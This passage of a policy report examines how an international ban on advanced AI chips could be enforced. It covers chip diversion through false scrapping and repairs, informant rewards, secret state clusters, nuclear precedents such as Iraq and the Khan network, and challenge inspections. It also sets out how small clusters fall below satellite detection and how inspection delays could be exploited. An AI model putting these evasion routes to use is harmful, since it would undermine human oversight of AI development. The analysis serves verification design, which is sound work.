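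The usual safeguards come from nuclear shipments. The sender gives notice, an inspector seals the load, and the sender and receiver report the serial numbers separately, so that neither one alone can change the list unnoticed. For chips, the receiver could also be required to switch them on within a day or two, which would quickly expose dummies. Separate reports don't help if the sender and receiver are both involved in the theft, as they allegedly were in the Supermicro case, so an inspector has to be physically present at one end.

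How many chips are moved afterwards depends on whether the ban allows monitored production. If monitored production replaced a tenth of the world's chips each year, about 3 million new ones would travel to data centres annually, or around 1,000 eight-chip servers a day. If production stopped, the only regular traffic would be for repairs and the occasional move, and inspectors might be able to supervise nearly all of it in person.

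### Repairs and false scrapping

Data centres keep spare chips on shelves and send faulty ones away for repair. Meta recorded a fault rate of about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, 30 million chips would have some 2.7 million faults a year. A restart would clear many of these faults, but the rest would give technicians a legitimate reason to open servers and carry chips out.

Besides issuing new parts only in exchange for broken ones, governments could allow repairs only at a few supervised workshops. Operators could also install their spares and leave them idling, so that the spares respond to the same checks as other chips. This would use some electricity but leave much less in storage to steal.

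Scrapping is probably the more serious risk after a halt. If chips fail for good at about 10 per cent a year, owners will throw away around 3 million in the first year. Suppose one in 1,000 still works, either because somebody reported a good chip as dead or because nobody really destroyed it. That would put 3,000 chips, or about 5,000 H100e, on the black market. A buyer who collected them all could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. The diversion wouldn't raise an alarm, because the register would list them all as destroyed.

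MIRI's rule that a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction is meant to prevent this fraud. The rule works only if inspectors know that the object being shredded is the chip listed on the certificate. They can't identify a dead chip electronically, and the allegations about Sun's hair dryer suggest that a sticker is weak proof of identity. Marks etched into the chip would be harder to transfer.

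Certified destruction has failed before with goods that were far easier to guard. Between 1988 and 1992, workers at the Bank of England's incineration plant in Essex stole more than £600,000 in old banknotes meant for burning. The notes had serial numbers, but nobody could check them after a burn to confirm which notes had been destroyed. With chips, it would be safer for two people from different organisations to break the silicon as soon as it leaves the server. Many data centres already treat old hard drives in a similar way to protect their customers' data. Nobody would then have a reason to steal the broken pieces on their way to a certification site.

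### Paying people to report thefts

Large schemes involve many people, any of whom could go to the police. Prosecutors in Taiwan describe a case involving a chipmaker, a server maker, a distributor, a dealer, a data centre, a customs agent and a trading company. The Supermicro indictment describes brokers, a logistics firm and executives at the buyer, as well as thousands of dummy servers that somebody had to supply.

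If ten people know about a scheme and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because organisers choose accomplices they trust and people who share the profits have reason to keep quiet. A reward can make reporting more attractive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large fraud cases. At the same rates, an informant would have received between $2.1 million and $6.4 million of the $21.2 million that Flying Tiger's head allegedly made, quite possibly more than some of the accused expected to earn.

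The reward would have to keep up with the black-market price. It would also have to go to people who took part in the scheme, at least those with minor roles, because often nobody else knows about it. Paying participants is unattractive, but prosecutors already make similar bargains with defendants.

Rewards for reporting theft would do little to stop a lone technician who takes a few chips a year from a scrap bin, because no accomplice could report the theft before the sale. The exchange of parts and supervised destruction would have to prevent most thefts of that kind. Shipments on the scale of the Supermicro case would be hard to repeat under a ban with competent inspectors, because too many people would have to cooperate and too many records would have to match. Thefts of a few servers a year seem likely to continue somewhere among thousands of sites, and that is all a cache of 1,000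 H100e would need to keep running. An employee who noticed such a theft could report it safely only if the local authorities weren't behind it.

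## Could a government keep its own secret supply?

Catching chip smugglers is mostly the job of police and prosecutors, who answer to governments. A ban would therefore be weakest where a government wanted the chips itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts secret state projects first on its list of likely violators, ahead of AI companies and rogue academics. Such a project would be good at security and might have its own hidden data centres, and inspectors might not know it exists.

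A government could get forbidden chips in three ways. A government that joined the agreement could leave some of its own chips off the register or let smugglers work on its territory. One that never joined could buy chips from people in countries that did.

### What a state can offer that a criminal can't

A government that under-reports its chips already has them, so it doesn't need smugglers. It also compiles the register that inspectors start from. It can put a cluster on a military base, supply the power itself, and jail any employee who talks. Article VII of MIRI's draft allows for some secrecy by letting sites that matter for national security have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues still want somebody to verify what the chips at these sites are doing, but they included this provision because armies and intelligence agencies may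 own more than 16 H100e for reasons unrelated to AI and refuse to let foreigners in.

Sales records limit how much a party can hide. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified programme bought its chips through a channel that left invoices. But they suggest that foreign inspectors might see only samples of those records, and for chips made in China the records would be Chinese ones.

Money would rarely stop a government. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. They draw around 10 megawatts (MW), so their electricity would cost roughly $9 million a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. If a production halt pushed the black-market price to $146,000 a chip, the lower figure in the earlier illustration, the same cluster would cost about $1.5 billion, which many governments could afford but few criminals could.

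A government that tolerates smugglers helps them mostly by doing nothing. CNAS (2025) cites resellers and start-ups in China who said chips banned for export there were easy to get. They had little reason to fear the police, since selling the chips in China is legal. The smuggled chips that Epoch AI could trace through indictments and press reports alone had about a quarter as much computing power as the chips China bought legally or made itself. Each party to a ban would have to outlaw this trade, but it could do so and then assign very few police to enforce the law. Other countries would find it hard to tell whether it was unwilling or unable to catch smugglers. Local officials might also protect the trade against the national government's wishes.

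A country that hasn't joined the ban has the least need for secrecy, because its own laws allow the cluster. It can build an ordinary data centre and guard it with soldiers, but it will have difficulty getting the chips. It can help its buyers with cash, diplomats and state-owned companies, and can refuse to extradite them if another country brings charges. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects export controls to keep most chips away from such countries, and would add import bans on their AI services to make staying out expensive.

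### Iraq's uranium programme

Iraq ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969. The treaty required it to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors from the IAEA. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iraq then began a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. The programme came to employ several thousand people.

Iraq had help that a private group could hardly have bought. In 1987 an Iraqi front company took over Matrix Churchill, a British maker of machine tools, and German engineers supplied centrifuge designs. For its main enrichment plants, Iraq chose a method that the United States had used in the 1940s and then largely abandoned. The method uses enormous amounts of electricity, but Iraq could make much of the equipment itself, and foreign governments weren't watching for the parts.

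IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year to check the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. It was all still there in November 1990. Some of the secret work was going on in other buildings at the site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. By then Iraq's leaders had also ordered their scientists to extract uranium from the declared fuel and build one bomb quickly, but the Gulf War interrupted them.

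The programme came to light because Iraq lost that war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to open its weapons programmes to inspection. A defector described the enrichment equipment, and in late June inspectors photographed some of it on lorries leaving a base near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted in July that it had been enriching uranium. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began, but inspectors eventually found more than 20.

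### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges to enrich uranium. He took the designs home in 1975 and later ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. Pakistan never joined the NPT. It bought much of what it needed from European companies, as a country outside a chip ban might buy chips.

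Khan later became a seller. His network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran from about 1987, to North Korea in the 1990s, and to Libya from 1997. Pakistan's government denied authorising the sales. But Khan ran a state laboratory with its own foreign suppliers, and for years nobody supervised him closely, so the government at the very least failed to stop him.

Libya, a party to the NPT, ordered 10,000 centrifuges and reportedly agreed to pay about $100 million. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and workshops in Europe, Turkey and South Africa worked on others. A businessman in Dubai coordinated the shipments. The Malaysian company said it didn't know what the parts were for, and the Malaysian police concluded that it had broken no law.

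American and British intelligence had followed the network for several years and had informants inside it. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials unloaded centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya had already opened secret talks with both governments, and it renounced its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day. Iran's purchases had stayed secret for about 15 years, until an opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002.

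Iraq might have become a customer too. According to Iraqi papers that inspectors obtained in 1995, a middleman offered Iraq a bomb design and help with centrifuges on Khan's behalf in October 1990. The Iraqis suspected a trap and asked for samples first, and then the Gulf War began. Scher and colleagues don't count on sting operations against governments, but in this case the suspicion of one made Iraq hesitate.

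### What the nuclear rules achieved

The NPT and related export controls didn't stop supply in these cases, but they probably slowed it. Iraq worked on enrichment for about nine years without making enough material for a bomb, partly because it had to use an outdated method and buy through intermediaries. After six years, Libya still had many of its centrifuge parts in boxes. Weak engineering explains some of the delay in both countries. Iran and North Korea had more skill and more time, and both built working centrifuge plants.

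Defectors, dissidents, spies and a military defeat, rather than routine inspections, exposed these programmes. We know only about the ones that somebody found, so we can't infer from the record how often secret programmes succeed.

Governments tightened the rules after each failure. In 1992 the main nuclear suppliers began controlling many industrial goods that could also help make a bomb. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a stronger inspection agreement, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that sign it. After the Khan affair, the Security Council required every state to have export controls on goods for weapons of mass destruction. This addressed the kind of gap that had let a Malaysian factory make centrifuge parts without breaking the law. Taiwan's export law had a similar gap in the server case. A universal ban would close that gap on paper from the first day,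 which is an advantage over today's export controls.

However, slowing a chip programme would achieve less than slowing a nuclear one. Half an order of centrifuge parts may be nearly useless, and even a complete plant needs months or years to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Chips can be used as soon as they are installed, so half an order provides half the computing power. A state that wanted 10,000 H100e and got only 5,000 could still exceed MIRI's training limit within days.

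It is harder for a state to become self-sufficient in chips than in centrifuges. Iran bought centrifuges and learned from them how to make its own. Outside China and the countries that already make advanced chips, no state could do the same with an H100, so it would have to keep smuggling in chips or let its cluster wear out.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Satellites had photographed Iraq's largest enrichment plant before the war, but analysts didn't recognise what it was. A large AI data centre is easier to recognise because of its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100e give off about 10 MW of heat, which usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building stands out, because in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings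 under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

Smaller clusters lose this distinguishing feature:

| Cluster | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Evidence from satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | A test program found every site above this size |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | The same program missed all four sites of 0.5 to 3.2 MW |
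| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No sites this small in the test |

The test program is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100e rests on this one analysis. Four misses are very little evidence, because a program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The test seems to have included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 10,000 H100e. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have sharper images and can combine them with other sources.

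The test may be too optimistic in another respect, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a large country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI, which maps American data centres, as warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any of the usual sources, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. A 100 MW site could run about 100,000 H100s, ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold. Most American owners also aren't trying to hide their sites.

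Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out with full confidence that a government was deliberately hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult, but they have studied concealment only briefly and call the uncertainty large. The only upper limit they give is the number of chips missing from the records, which they estimate at around a million worldwide, because a government can't hide more than that.

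Other evidence could narrow the search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking the companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips, and following up social media posts about unexplained construction. Electricity records can show a load that stays level day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough to check individually, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors can use satellites without permission, but they would need the utility's cooperation to see electricity records and the government's permission to fly aircraft over its territory. A government with something to hide could refuse both.

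People are probably the best source of information about small clusters. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for checking another country for clusters as small as 10,000 H100e, somewhat useful at 1,000, and no help below that. They rate whistleblowers as very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100e.

### Inspections, informers and force

Supporters of a ban propose challenge inspections for sites that satellites can't settle. Under MIRI's draft, a party that suspects a hidden cluster can request one of these short-notice visits to an undeclared site. Once the Executive Council approves, the host has to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles as they leave. That's probably fast enough to catch 10,000 chips, which would fill about 1,250 servers, but not the two or three servers it takes to pass MIRI's limit.

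The Council can approve an inspection only by consensus so, read literally, the draft lets the United States or China veto an inspection on its own soil. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. Even so, Scher points out that no state has ever requested one. The draft also allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country unless the Council raises the number, so checking 100 suspicious buildings could take five years.

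The other side would at least learn something from a veto. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the Coalition Technical Body would have to pass them everything it learned. If satellite images and a defector pointed to the same building and the host refused to open it, few governments would believe an innocent explanation.

The draft offers informants and their families asylum and safe passage out of the country, and it forbids parties to punish them. A state project needs many people, which should make a report more likely. If 500 people knew about a project and each had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 39 per cent. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and Iraq's record suggests it could be too high. Thousands of people worked in Iraq's programme for most of a decade before a defector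 gave inspectors a decisive lead. Secret police can punish relatives who stay behind, and some staff will believe they are serving their country. Scher and colleagues mention paying informants but worry that governments would see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

If inspectors found a violation, the Council could require closer monitoring, order the state to give up its chips, or call for sanctions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of what a state would face if it defied such an agreement. North Korea is an awkward example, because it left the NPT, tested a bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons after nearly two decades of UN sanctions.

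The last resort is to disable the site. Article XII allows a party to use sabotage, seizure or military force to stop somebody from building superintelligence, and asks the other parties not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Disabling a site also requires knowing where the chips are. The threat might well deter a small non-party with one large data centre, but it's much less believable against China or the United States, both of which could answer a strike with nuclear weapons.

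A party could also leave openly. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government leaving because it wanted those chips would have a strong reason to ignore these requirements.

### When nobody can prove compliance

Critics answer that an agreement like this could fail even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that this suspicion could bring down the agreement. It would be hard to dispel, because a government can't prove that it has no cluster too small for satellites to find.

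Iraq is again the obvious precedent. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Search teams later found no active nuclear programme. Iraq had lied before and had obstructed inspectors for years, so many people didn't believe its denials when they were largely true.

*Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tries to design an agreement that survives this distrust. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and it assumes that each side hides the rest. A country with 10 million H100e would therefore hide 150,000. The group calculates that a hidden project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, by which time the two countries should have achieved what they want from the agreement.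 In *Additional Research for Plan A*, however, the group reports that its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain. The ten-year estimate is also for a plan in which lawful AI keeps improving for several years. Under MIRI's much lower limits, the same hidden chips could put a cheating country ahead sooner.

More openness would reduce suspicion, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns in *Verification of Frontier AI* that even the location or size of a data centre may reveal military secrets. Hardware that could verify how chips were being used without revealing anything else would avoid this problem. The board found no agreement on whether such hardware could work between rival states. Some estimates put it at two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others held that it was impossible. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because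 physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, but a suspicious military will resist granting that access.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rivals could keep such a bargain. Both countries stop developing more capable AI, and one of them starts six months ahead. The less time each has to respond if the other secretly resumes, the more it must spend on monitoring. The agreement can hold only while neither side has to spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, that requires a response time of at least 6.9 months.

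At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up, so there is time to spare. But its computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret restart would go faster the later it came. After about 19 months, the response time drops below 6.9 months and the agreement can no longer hold. If monitoring cost half as much, this would happen after about 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't hold even at the start.

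Gan assumes most of these inputs, so the dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. The model also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the risk of letting a rival inspect, which probably makes agreement look easier than it is. Even when the two countries could cooperate, the model has another stable outcome in which both race because each expects the other to.

A production halt would remove most of the growth in computing power that shortens the response time in this model, but training methods would still improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e could do what would have taken 270,000 at the start. MIRI's draft therefore bans research into better training methods, but a government could continue it in secret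 with very little hardware. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100e, which is half of what the draft lets anyone keep undeclared.
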